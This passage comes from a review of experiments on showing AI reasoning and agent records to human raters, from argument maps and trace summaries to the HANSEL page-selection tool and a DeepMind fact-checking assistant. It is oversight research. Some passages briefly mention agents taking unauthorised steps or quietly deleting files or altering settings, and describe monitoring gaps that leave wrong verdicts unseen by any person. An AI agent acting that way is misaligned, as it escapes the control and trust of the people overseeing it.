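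- **Template:** the model finds a general method for that type of problem and fills in the details.

For the bagel problem, a plan-first trace would start with a plan to find the cost of the bagels and subtract it from $23, while a subproblem trace would start with the question of how much the bagels cost.

The problems covered school arithmetic, logic, and factual questions that draw on more than one passage. Lim and colleagues kept 27 problems that GPT-5 got right in all six forms, and used nine of them to test error detection. They injected a wrong calculation or a false premise into some of the traces for those nine. Each of the 50 participants saw one of the nine problems in all six forms, in random order. Of the single-chain traces they judged, about half were faulty.

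The last two columns of the table give two versions of the localisation score. Lim and colleagues count only the people who named a step. The final column covers every faulty trace, even those where the person saw no error or couldn't say where it was.

| Form | Votes for most helpful | False alarms | Right step, among those who named one | Right step, among all faulty traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
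| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |
| Plan first | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Subproblems | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 19 of 26 (73%) |
| Template | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |

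(Five people saw no difference in helpfulness. The majority-vote row has more judgements because people judged several chains each.)

The false-alarm result is weak. Step-by-step text produced 2 false alarms out of 26, and the plan-first form produced 5 out of 26. If the forms were equally good and the judgements independent, a gap that large would occur about 40% of the time. The count also includes people who answered "I cannot determine", which is not quite the same as reporting an error.

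The gap in localisation is much bigger. Under the same assumptions, a difference as large as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the judgements were not independent. Lim and colleagues put errors into the factual problems only for the subproblem and template forms, so the plan-first and step-by-step scores each come from six faulty traces. One or two hard-to-locate errors could have lowered the plan-first score considerably.

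A plan may also make it unclear where a mistake is. If the plan says to pay for six bagels and a later step multiplies six by three, a reader could reasonably mark either place, but only one counts as correct. Consistent with this, none of the 12 people who found the right step in a plan-first trace chose the type of error the researchers had recorded, compared with 10 of the 21 who did so in step-by-step text.

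People noticed that a trace was wrong about equally often in every form, between 92 and 96 per cent of the time. This may be partly because they saw the same problem six times. After one or two correct traces they knew the answer, so a trace that reached a different one would stand out. The plan-first form made people worse at identifying the wrong step, but it would have made little difference to someone who only had to accept or reject the output.

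The plan did not make the reasoning much clearer either. When Lim and colleagues asked participants where the reasoning changed direction, 60 per cent named a step in the plan-first form and 58 per cent in step-by-step text. Participants' agreement on which step mattered most was 0.26 for the plan-first form and 0.30 for step-by-step text, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

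People said they would rely most on step-by-step text, which averaged 4.04 out of 5, followed by the plan-first form at 3.88. The researchers had put no errors into the problem that people rated, so high reliance was reasonable, but the ratings don't show whether people would have relied as much on a faulty trace.

### Why plain text did worst in one study and best in the other

Plain text came last in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but in Lim and colleagues' experiment it had the best scores for both false alarms and localisation. The two experiments used different kinds of plain text. In the first, students read a series of paragraphs and typed in the faulty step. In the second, every form of reasoning appeared as numbered steps, and participants picked a step from a list. Lim and colleagues' plain text therefore already had some of the organisation that Zhou and colleagues added to make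 their interactive text.

Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in four ways, so their formats are close to informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, while Lim and colleagues had the model generate new reasoning for each form. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the traces differed in length, wording and detail, and that the prompts may explain some of the differences in results. A plan adds statements for the reader to check and raises the question of whether the model followed it.

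Both results would make sense if raters do better when the inputs to each step are easy to find and worse when they have more material to check. Neither team tested this directly. A direct test would show raters step-by-step and plan-first reasoning, each as paragraphs and as a graph, with the same mistake in all four versions.

### Argument maps

An argument map is a diagram of claims, with lines showing which ones support or oppose others. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared maps with text in an online experiment with 204 people. GPT-5.4 mapped the argument for an answer, and the software produced a text version and a graphical version from that map. The text had headings and bullet points, like an ordinary chatbot reply. The graphical version shortened each claim to a few words, such as "5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty", and showed the full sentence when the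 reader pointed at it. Lines for support and objection had different colours, and readers could collapse branches.

Roughly half the participants worked on verbal logic problems. Some of these involved using a list of times and activities to work out when a person could have gone to the park. Others involved tracking seven objects as people swapped them. The other participants did visual puzzles, working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing picture. Each person answered 15 problems, first alone and then again after reading the model's argument. In five of the 15, the argument supported a wrong answer.

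GPT-5.4 wrote each of those five arguments to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen at random, so the arguments did not contain the usual kind of injected errors. Wang and colleagues examined 60 such arguments and found that half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, and 43 per cent contained false or invented evidence. These flaws almost never appeared in arguments for correct answers, so a careful reader could look for them as signs of a wrong answer.

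The table shows the effect of seeing the map instead of the text. The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the interaction terms in the researchers' statistical model, and the researchers don't list either effect among the significant differences.

| Effect of the map compared with text | Verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong argument | −14.4 points | about +11 points |
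| Rejected a right argument | about +3 points | +18.6 points |
| Replaced a wrong argument's answer with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Rating of mental effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

On verbal problems, readers of the map followed far fewer wrong arguments and rejected only slightly more right ones. The map seems to have helped them tell right arguments from wrong ones, not just made them more likely to reject arguments. The study by Zhou and colleagues could not establish this. Readers of the map took no longer. Overall accuracy rose by only about three points because only a third of the arguments were wrong.

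The map helped mainly on the hard verbal problems, where people followed wrong arguments 19.9 percentage points less often with it. It made no clear difference on the easy ones, but the evidence there is thin because only one of the five came with a wrong argument. Similarly, the line helped in the mazes only when the maze was big enough to be hard.

When they used the map, people who said they enjoy effortful thinking showed a larger drop in following wrong arguments than other readers did. They also showed a larger rise in rejecting right ones, so some of their improvement came from being more suspicious overall.

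The map did harm on the visual puzzles at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the map and the task. To check a claim about a shape, the reader has to leave the map and find the shape in the grid, and the claim's position on the map doesn't help them find it. Some participants, including more than a quarter of those who had read the text version, asked for highlighting on the pictures.

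Wang and colleagues also argue that the map gave people a false sense of understanding. People did spend less time on each puzzle with it (28.2 seconds against 36.7), and they were more satisfied. But if false confidence in the AI were the whole explanation, people should have accepted more of its arguments, both right and wrong, and they rejected many more right ones. Many of them may have been unable to get what they needed from the map.

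Both versions came from the same argument, but the map also had shorter wording and collapsible branches, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of drawing lines between claims. The wording may matter a good deal. In earlier design sessions with ten people, Wang and colleagues tried maps with whole sentences in the boxes, and participants complained that it was like reading the text again.

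### Graphs of long traces

The problems in these experiments take a few steps, but a model's reasoning trace can have more than a hundred. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for traces of that length. It splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then looks for errors by searching the web for evidence about factual claims and by translating inferences into formal logic for a program to check.

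The results appear in three linked views. One shows all the steps along a line, with red arcs from each suspected error to the later steps it affects. Another groups the steps into sections with short summaries and links premises to conclusions. The third shows the original text.

One user, a mathematics student, was checking a 97-step trace of a calculation with unknown digits. She selected the final answer, which the tool had marked as depending on an error, and followed the red path back to where the error started. The model had borrowed one from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the tool had done the searching, but she still had to compare the step with the problem to see what was wrong.

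The evidence that ReasonDiag helps people check reasoning is much weaker than the evidence for the shorter formats. Sixteen people tried it on two traces and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that it works better than reading plain text, but they had no comparison group that read plain text, and the ratings measure users' opinions of the tool, not how many errors they found.

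The tool's error detection is unreliable. Chen and colleagues tested it on 13 traces in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average it caught 80 per cent of the errors in a trace, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it marked were wrong. They chose this balance because they thought a missed error would send the user back to searching the whole text. In one trace it found every error, but only about one mark in twenty was right, mainly because it wrongly marked an early sentence as false and then also marked the sentences that depended on it. Mistakes that spread in this way made up 44 per cent of its false marks.

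Long traces also make the diagram harder to read. In the pulley problem no location has more than two neighbours, but in a long trace dozens of later steps can depend on one early result. Users said that once many links crossed, they could not tell which steps were connected. They also found it easier to locate a suspicious step than to explain what was wrong with it. They could confirm factual errors quickly because the tool supplied evidence from the web, but for subtle logical errors they still had to read back through the argument.

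### The formats people prefer

Several of these experiments also asked people what they thought of the formats, and the answers only sometimes matched the results. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, students rated the graph highest for understanding the solution and finding errors, and it also had the best scores. However, they most wanted the interactive text for studying mathematics.

People only slightly preferred the plan-first form, which got 13 votes against 11 for step-by-step text, though Lim and colleagues emphasise this preference. People had some idea of what helped them. When asked which form made errors easiest to detect, 16 of the 50 chose step-by-step text, more than chose any other form. When asked which made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose subproblems and 10 chose step-by-step text, although step-by-step text had the better score.

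Satisfaction and performance diverged most clearly in the argument-map experiment. The map helped people on verbal problems but left them less satisfied, and on visual puzzles they performed worse with it but were more satisfied. Each person saw only one format, so the ratings come from separate groups, and no one chose between the two formats.

Comments from the verbal group suggest one reason. About 23 per cent of the map users in that group linked their confidence in the design to whether the AI's reasoning was accurate, compared with 6 per cent in the visual group. One participant wrote that after finding a mistake they no longer trusted the AI to give a correct answer. A display can be less pleasant to use because it exposes the AI's mistakes. A company that chose between map and text by satisfaction scores would have dropped the map for the logic problems and kept it for the picture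 puzzles.

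## How much of the reasoning to show

In any layout, a rater might see the answer alone, a summary of the reasoning, the full reasoning trace, or a selected part of the trace.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, has an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The answer is 21. A rater who sees only that answer can check it by dividing both numbers by 21, which gives 51 and 22. These share no factor greater than 1, so 21 is right, but the rater had to think of this check without help from the model.

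The example also includes a summary of Claude's reasoning, which consists mainly of three divisions:

> 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
> 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
> 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Each line divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder, and the last remainder before zero is the answer. A rater who knows this method can check each line in a few seconds. If the summary had included only the name of Euclid's method and Claude's answer, 21, the rater would have had no steps to check. A summary can also leave out a wrong step from the trace or replace it with a corrected version.

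A full trace includes steps that the answer doesn't depend on. Anthropic describes Claude as trying approaches and abandoning the ones that fail. A mistake in an abandoned attempt doesn't affect the answer, so the rater first has to work out which steps the answer depends on. While designing ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues asked people about this work. Several complained that traces were too long and had no summary, and four could not connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some began with the model's plan and others with its key assumptions, while one looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself.

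Showing raters only part of a trace gives them less to read, but they then depend on whoever chose that part. Showing only the answer gives them the least to read, but they can't locate errors in reasoning they don't see. Lim and colleagues note that experimenters need visible steps to plant an error for people to locate.

### What AI products show at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not give customers the full reasoning traces of the models they host. Developers using Claude can get only a summary written by a different model. Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers who use Anthropic's API get the summary only if they request it. A setting still in testing hides the reasoning but shows short progress notes that some models write between tool calls. Anthropic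 warns that several models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in a reply.

Google has a similar policy for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. According to *Gemini thinking*, developers can switch on "thought summaries", and the programming interface outputs only the summary. Google suggests reading them when a response is unexpected.

OpenAI says its reasoning models reason internally before they respond. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, its hosted models do not return that reasoning in full, but the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, do. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, quotes a choice between "auto", "concise" and "detailed" summaries for hosted models, and reports a fault that left concise summaries empty on three models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in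 ChatGPT* describes a control over how much the model thinks, which is different from how much of its thinking people see.

These limits apply to customers. Anthropic's servers can decrypt the full reasoning, so the company could in principle show it to its own raters. Outside researchers who want to test full traces have to use another kind of model, such as gpt-oss, and this complicates the main experiment on the subject.

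### Answer, summary and full trace compared

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people in the United States solve ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. One problem asks which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. An AI chat appeared beside each problem, and participants had to consult it at least once before answering.

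One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw the answer and a short summary of the AI's reasoning. The third saw the full trace, followed by a button that revealed the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right half the time, so someone who always copied its answer would score 5 out of 10.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
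| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and enjoyment, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Participants who saw the full trace solved fewer problems than those who saw a summary or only the answer (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Summaries made no clear difference compared with the answer alone. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 problems out of ten to a gain of about 0.2, so a large benefit is unlikely. Both summaries and full traces raised trust and made the chat more enjoyable.

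All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, but the full-trace group had solved fewer than the others, so it overestimated by more. In every group, a person's confidence in an answer was only a weak guide to whether it was right. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random from the same person, that person had been more confident in the right one about 59 per cent of the time if shown the AI's answer alone or a summary, and 56 per cent of the time if shown the full trace. Chance would give 50 per cent, and the differences between groups were not significant.

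People who enjoyed the chat more tended to overestimate their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people took a smooth, engaging interaction as a sign that they were doing well. Thinking they had done well could also have made people enjoy the chat more, since they rated their enjoyment after the task. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking also overestimated slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

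#### Why the full-trace result is uncertain

The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while GPT-5 supplied the answers and summaries for the other two groups. The researchers kept only problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the models may still have differed in style or in how persuasive their mistakes were. The result might therefore be due to the model rather than the length of its reasoning.

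Another difference is the button, which Fernandes and colleagues argue should have helped the full-trace group by letting people form their own answer before seeing the AI's. But it also let people skip the AI's answer, and those who did had to work out the model's conclusion from a long trace.

Like any accuracy figure, the score out of ten also doesn't show whether people followed right advice or overruled wrong advice. A person could score about 5.5 by copying nearly every answer, or by rejecting one of the AI's five right answers and solving one or two of the five problems it got wrong. Participants' comments point towards copying. About 35 per cent of the full-trace group said they used the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28 per cent of the summary group. In the full-trace group, 21 per cent said they worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's reasoning,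 compared with 29 per cent of the summary group. Another 10 per cent of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some asked the model to shorten it.

The account of over-reliance by Vasconcelos and colleagues predicts more copying when an explanation is hard to check, as with the written moves in the mazes. Fernandes and colleagues instead take it to predict that long, effortful explanations reduce over-reliance, so they see their result as evidence against it. The Voltaire question shows that a trace may do little to make checking easier. A reader can follow every sentence about what makes two remarks parallel and still have to judge whether they are. Fernandes and colleagues propose a further study comparing such problems with ones that people can check using a calculator, a search or a software test.

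The comparison between summaries and the answer alone is cleaner, because GPT-5 produced both and people saw the answer without pressing a button. The summary made people trust the AI more but didn't help them solve more problems. However, as in the maze studies, these people had to find the right answer themselves. A summary with a visible mistake might be more useful to someone rating an answer than to someone solving the problem.

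The summary also did not clearly save time. Sessions averaged 43 minutes with the answer alone, 51 with the full trace and 59 with the summary, although the two groups that saw reasoning also answered extra questions after each problem.

### The length of a short explanation

The participants in a smaller experiment did act as raters. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 people $70 an hour to judge whether GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. Most of the participants made analytical decisions in their jobs. Each response had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and was 42 to 150 words long.

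According to the passage in one question, freedom of speech is important in modern society, and no country that dictates public opinion by law is a democracy. The task was to decide whether the passage assumes that free speech has not always been an important part of democracy. The model answered "no", with the analysis that the passage is about the present and does not depend on any claim about history. The researchers planted errors in seven of the 15 questions by changing the conclusion and leaving the analysis as it was. In this question, a planted error would have been a "yes" after an analysis that supported "no".

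Friedman and colleagues then divided the responses into thirds by length and used a statistical model to estimate how often people would judge each kind correctly. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Length of response | Correct judgement of a wrong response | Correct judgement of a right response |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42) | 72% (53–85) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71) | 81% (72–88) |
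| Long | 31% (17–49) | 80% (54–93) |

By these estimates, people accepted about three-quarters of short responses, whether right or wrong, which gives a d' of about −0.1. The d' was about 1.0 for medium responses and 0.3 for long ones. If the estimates are accurate, medium length helped people tell right responses from wrong ones and didn't only make them more suspicious.

The evidence for an ideal length is weak, however. With seven wrong responses spread over three lengths, each estimate in the middle column depends on only two or three responses. One medium-length response with an especially obvious contradiction could have produced much of the advantage. The researchers did not write each explanation at several lengths, so length also varied with the question. They suggest a better test would give the same information in versions of about 50, 100 and 150 words.

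The errors were also unusual because a rater could find them by comparing the conclusion with the analysis above it, and some participants did notice a sudden switch at the end. A model's own mistakes often lie in the analysis, where this comparison would not reveal them. All the responses were short, and even the "long" ones had fewer than the 250 words that Palod and colleagues allowed for a summary of a trace.

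### Letting people open the reasoning when they want it

Another option is to show the answer first and let people open the reasoning if they want it. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing the reasoning immediately or after a short delay. The 68 participants each saw an AI's answers to six factual questions and decided whether to accept each one. How the reasoning appeared made no significant difference to acceptance, trust or confidence. People accepted 89 per cent of answers when they saw the reasoning immediately, 95 per cent when it appeared after a delay and 88 per cent when they had to press a button to see it.

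Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a useful difference. The delayed group's true acceptance rate might be anywhere from about 2 points below the button group's to 16 points above it. The study did detect an effect of wording, which was easier to detect because every participant saw all the versions. Acceptance was 96 per cent when the reasoning ended with a statement that the model was confident, and 84 per cent when it ended with a statement of doubt.

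The study also cannot show which arrangement helps people catch wrong answers. Half the explanations contained a deliberate flaw, but the flaw did not have to affect the answer. For example, one flawed explanation places Miami in California but still concludes that the city is not on the American West Coast, so anyone who accepted that answer was right. Acceptance fell from 94 per cent with sound explanations to 86 per cent with flawed ones, but for a rater judging only the answer, that fall could mean more mistakes.

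Some participants asked for a summary with the full version available on request, and Sun and colleagues recommend this design. It lets a rater look up a doubtful step without reading everything. But the experiment did not test it, because the button only showed or hid the explanation and didn't let participants choose how much detail to see. Raters also have no reason to open the details unless they suspect a problem, and a good summary of bad reasoning may not make them suspicious.

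### Records too long to read

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a website or filling in a form. Its record mixes reasoning with page contents, clicks and error messages. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for that record. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1* warns that an agent may stay silent for minutes or finish with a message that covers only its last step.

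In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 records of agents doing tasks on real websites according to whether someone would need it to trace or verify the answer. Useful steps included search terms, filters, sorting choices and the facts behind the answer. Failed attempts, scrolling, login walls and repeated tries that found nothing new did not count. On average, 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in a record were useful, or about 25 per cent. Agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per task, and 2.2 of those contained something useful.

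One example is a search for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applied the student filter and sorted by price correctly, but searched Highland Park, a different city. A street address as the final answer would not make the mistake obvious. A link to the website might not help either, because it may open the page without the agent's search settings. To check the answer, a rater needs to see the page as the agent saw it, with the location, filter and sorting in place.

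#### How HANSEL selects and rebuilds pages

HANSEL is a tool designed to give people those pages. It first converts the record to a standard form, in which each step contains what the agent observed, how it reasoned, what it did and the web address. Consecutive steps at the same address count as one page. The tool then gives GPT-5.4 the user's request, the agent's answer and the whole sequence of pages. It asks GPT-5.4 to pick the pages that led to the answer and to leave out abandoned plans, blocked pages and redirects. GPT-5.4 also writes a title and a description for each page it keeps, and picks out the details that matter.

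Next, HANSEL opens each chosen page in a working browser window and repeats the agent's actions, such as typing a search, applying a filter or scrolling. It marks the important details in red. People can view several pages side by side or step through them on a timeline. They can also interact with the pages, so someone who notices "Highland Park" can change it to "Detroit" and see the right results without setting the filters again.

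The pages are live, so prices or listings may have changed since the agent's visit. A screenshot would preserve what the agent saw, but the rater could not search or sort it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the tool's choices with their own labels for the 96 records. The tool reduced 497 pages to 227. The researchers had marked about 80 per cent of those 227 pages as useful, so about 45 were unnecessary. The tool found 86 per cent of all the useful pages and missed about 29. Of the 532 details it picked out, 84 per cent were both visible on the page and relevant. In some of the other cases, GPT-5.4 had treated its own reasoning as something on the page.

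#### The user study

Fourteen people from a university each checked eight answers from agents, four right and four wrong. They used HANSEL for half the tasks and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other half. Both displays gave access to a step-by-step record. Participants had up to five minutes per task and could search the web. They had to submit the correct answer, either by keeping the agent's or replacing it.

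| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average time on correctly answered tasks | 168 s | 130 s |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence in the answer, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

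The time saved is the best-supported benefit (p < 0.001), and it was nearly the same when the researchers included tasks that people got wrong. At these speeds, four people with HANSEL could check about as many answers as five people without it.

The difference in accuracy was four answers out of 56 and was not significant (p = 0.29). The study is too small to show whether or how HANSEL affects accuracy. Accuracy also required correcting the agent's wrong answers, so someone who spotted a mistake but didn't find the correct result was counted as wrong.

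Confidence, however, rose significantly, by 1.2 points. Some of the increase may have been justified, but about a third of participants' final answers were still wrong when the agent had made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues saw some people confirm that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accept its answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

HANSEL also changed where people looked. In about a quarter of the tasks they got right with the ordinary display, people went straight to an outside browser and redid the task. With HANSEL they never began that way, and they finished half of the tasks they got right without leaving the tool. This explains much of the time saved, but it also means many people saw only what the tool had selected.

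### What a rater loses when the selection misses something

A rater who sees no evidence for part of an answer can't tell whether the agent never looked for it or the tool failed to include it. In one record, the user asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, and the agent answered from prior knowledge rather than a web page. Zhang and colleagues point out that HANSEL would show no evidence pages here, which would warn the user to check further. But if the tool often misses useful pages, raters will either waste time on false alarms or learn to ignore missing evidence.

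Losing evidence against the answer is more serious. HANSEL looks for pages that explain how the agent reached its conclusion, and it leaves out failed attempts. Suppose an agent is asked to find the cheapest flight across two websites, but the first site blocks it, so it reports the cheapest flight on the second. The pages from the second site support the answer, but the blocked page shows that the agent never compared the two sites. Zhang and colleagues did not count blocked pages as useful when they labelled the records, so a tool could score 100 per cent by their standard and still hide this mistake.

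The user study did not test this kind of omission. Its four wrong answers came from faulty filtering or sorting, or from misjudging what was on a page, and a person could find such mistakes by inspecting the right page. Participants could also open the step-by-step record if they thought something was missing. If a design removed that record to save space, raters would have to rely entirely on the selection.

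Giving the whole record to an AI judge does not solve the problem. *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate software through its screens, warns that models given a long record all at once may omit evidence or invent it. Its judge first lists what is visible in the screenshots, then matches the agent's claims and a list of required checks to those items, and finally decides whether the items support them. *EVIDENT* scores this support separately from whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess can be marked correct but unsupported. Human raters could give the same two verdicts. In the flight example, the rater would record that the answer may be right but the agent had not checked it.

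Other projects select evidence around a particular decision instead of the final answer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) starts from cases in which a user corrected an agent or rejected what it had done. For each case, annotators identify a decision that the agent should have referred back to the user, describe its effect on the task, and mark the smallest set of evidence that establishes it. This suits monitoring, where an agent may complete a task correctly but take a step that nobody authorised. However, the researchers kept only records with one such decision. Real records may contain several, and a rater who sees the evidence for one may stop looking for others.

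*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, describes a packet for human reviewers. It contains the user's objective, the relevant rule, the disputed part of the record, and the agent's actions with their results. It also shows the system's state before and after and lists the differences, which can reveal a deleted file or an altered setting even if the agent never mentions it. The packet also includes automated judges' verdicts, which could influence the reviewer.

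These reviewers see a record only under certain conditions, such as when the automated judges disagree, have low confidence or cannot explain something unusual. If the judges confidently agree on a wrong verdict and nothing else looks odd, no person sees the record. A developer could estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of all records in full. That would be slow, but possible for a small sample. Zhang and colleagues took about 20 hours to label every step in their 96 records, or roughly 12 minutes per record, while people using HANSEL took about two minutes to check an answer.

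## Evidence, highlights, verdicts and confidence

Designers also have to choose what kinds of material to show raters. A fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind can produce several kinds at once. In a sample report, the assistant checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It splits this into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily need. It quotes one web page that lists an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of raw strawberries. It then explains how the quotations bear on each claim, marks everything as accurate, and gives its confidence as "high (95%)".

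Each part affects what the rater does next. A rater who sees only the quotations has to compare 58.8 with 40 and reach a conclusion. If the verdict is also shown, the rater may adopt it without reading further. The confidence score makes adopting it seem more or less safe. Highlights, which other tools use, draw attention to some phrases and away from the rest.

According to another quotation in the strawberry report, fresh strawberries generally have between 5 and 50 mg per 100 g. At 5 mg, 100 g would cover only an eighth of an adult's daily need. The AI's explanation uses the 58.8 figure and leaves out the range, so a rater who reads only the explanation has no reason to question that figure.

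In a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of the Google DeepMind team said the worry behind their main experiment was that some displays might help raters more than others but also be more leading.

### Testing which parts to show

The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on human-written fact-checks. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence for and against each one, quotes the most useful parts of the search results word for word, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

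Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score is the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the score lies between 50 and 100 per cent.

The test set had 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. The assistant's verdict on whether a sentence was accurate matched the label from trained fact-checkers 87.7 per cent of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the verdict matched only 60.5 per cent of the time. People did better than that without help, so these are the sentences worth giving to a person, and the main comparison of displays uses them.

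Ten separate groups of about 72 raters each took part. One had no assistance, one saw the assistant's search results, and one saw the search results with the selected quotations. The display with quotations is evidence-only assistance, which leaves out the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Six groups saw different mixtures of reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the last group saw two reports arguing for opposite verdicts. All raters could search the web themselves, and the assisted groups saw warnings that the AI could be wrong.

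| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the other two in its row. One figure caption puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3 per cent, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3, which also fits the split.)

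Reasoning and verdicts together helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The AI was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on about 111. Compared with raters who had no assistance, those shown the reasoning and verdicts gave roughly 25 more correct ratings where the AI was right but about 18 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of about 7. Quotations alone added about 13 correct ratings where the AI was right and lost none where it was wrong.

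The measures d' and c show the same thing if agreeing with the AI's verdict counts as accepting it. Without assistance, d' is about 0.9 and c about −0.1. Adding the reasoning and verdicts leaves d' at about 0.9 but moves c to −0.6. Raters agreed with the AI much more often without getting much better at telling when it was right. With quotations alone, d' is about 1.2 and c about −0.2. These raters never saw the AI's verdict, so their agreement with it had to come from the evidence.

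The harm from showing raters both reasoning and verdicts has the strongest statistical support of these results (p < 0.001 on sentences the AI got wrong). Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without reasoning (p = 0.042). Over-reliance was not statistically significant when they saw the verdict alone, or reasoning without verdicts, but the closest of these comparisons only just missed the usual threshold, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing the verdict alone is safe.

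The overall benefit of quotations is less certain. Its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. Evidence-only assistance was significantly better than the verdict-and-confidence display and the opposing reports, but not significantly better than the other displays. It helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when the AI was wrong, which is as much a reason to favor it as its overall score.

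Selecting the quotations seems to have mattered, since raters who saw search results alone scored 68.7 per cent, about the same as those without assistance. They also took longer than any other group. But every form of assistance slowed raters down, and quotations slowed them more than some other forms.

Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not remove the over-reliance. In further groups, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent of their ratings right. Those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. A larger bonus did reduce over-reliance in the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but anyone could see the mistake in a maze by tracing the line, whereas a rater who wants to catch a bad fact-check may not know where to look. Among the fact-checking raters offered the bonus,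 the advantage of quotations was 3.5 points (72.4 against 68.9 per cent) and no longer significant.

### Sending people the items the AI is unsure about

Jain and colleagues also used the confidence score to decide which sentences people should rate. If the score was above 62 per cent, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise people rated the sentence, and the majority decided. About one sentence in seven went to people.

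| Who decides the 280 unsure sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Majority of unassisted raters | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Majority of raters with quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences are the same in every row, so the whole improvement comes from those 280. Overall, the share of wrong verdicts fell from 12.3 to 8.7 per cent.

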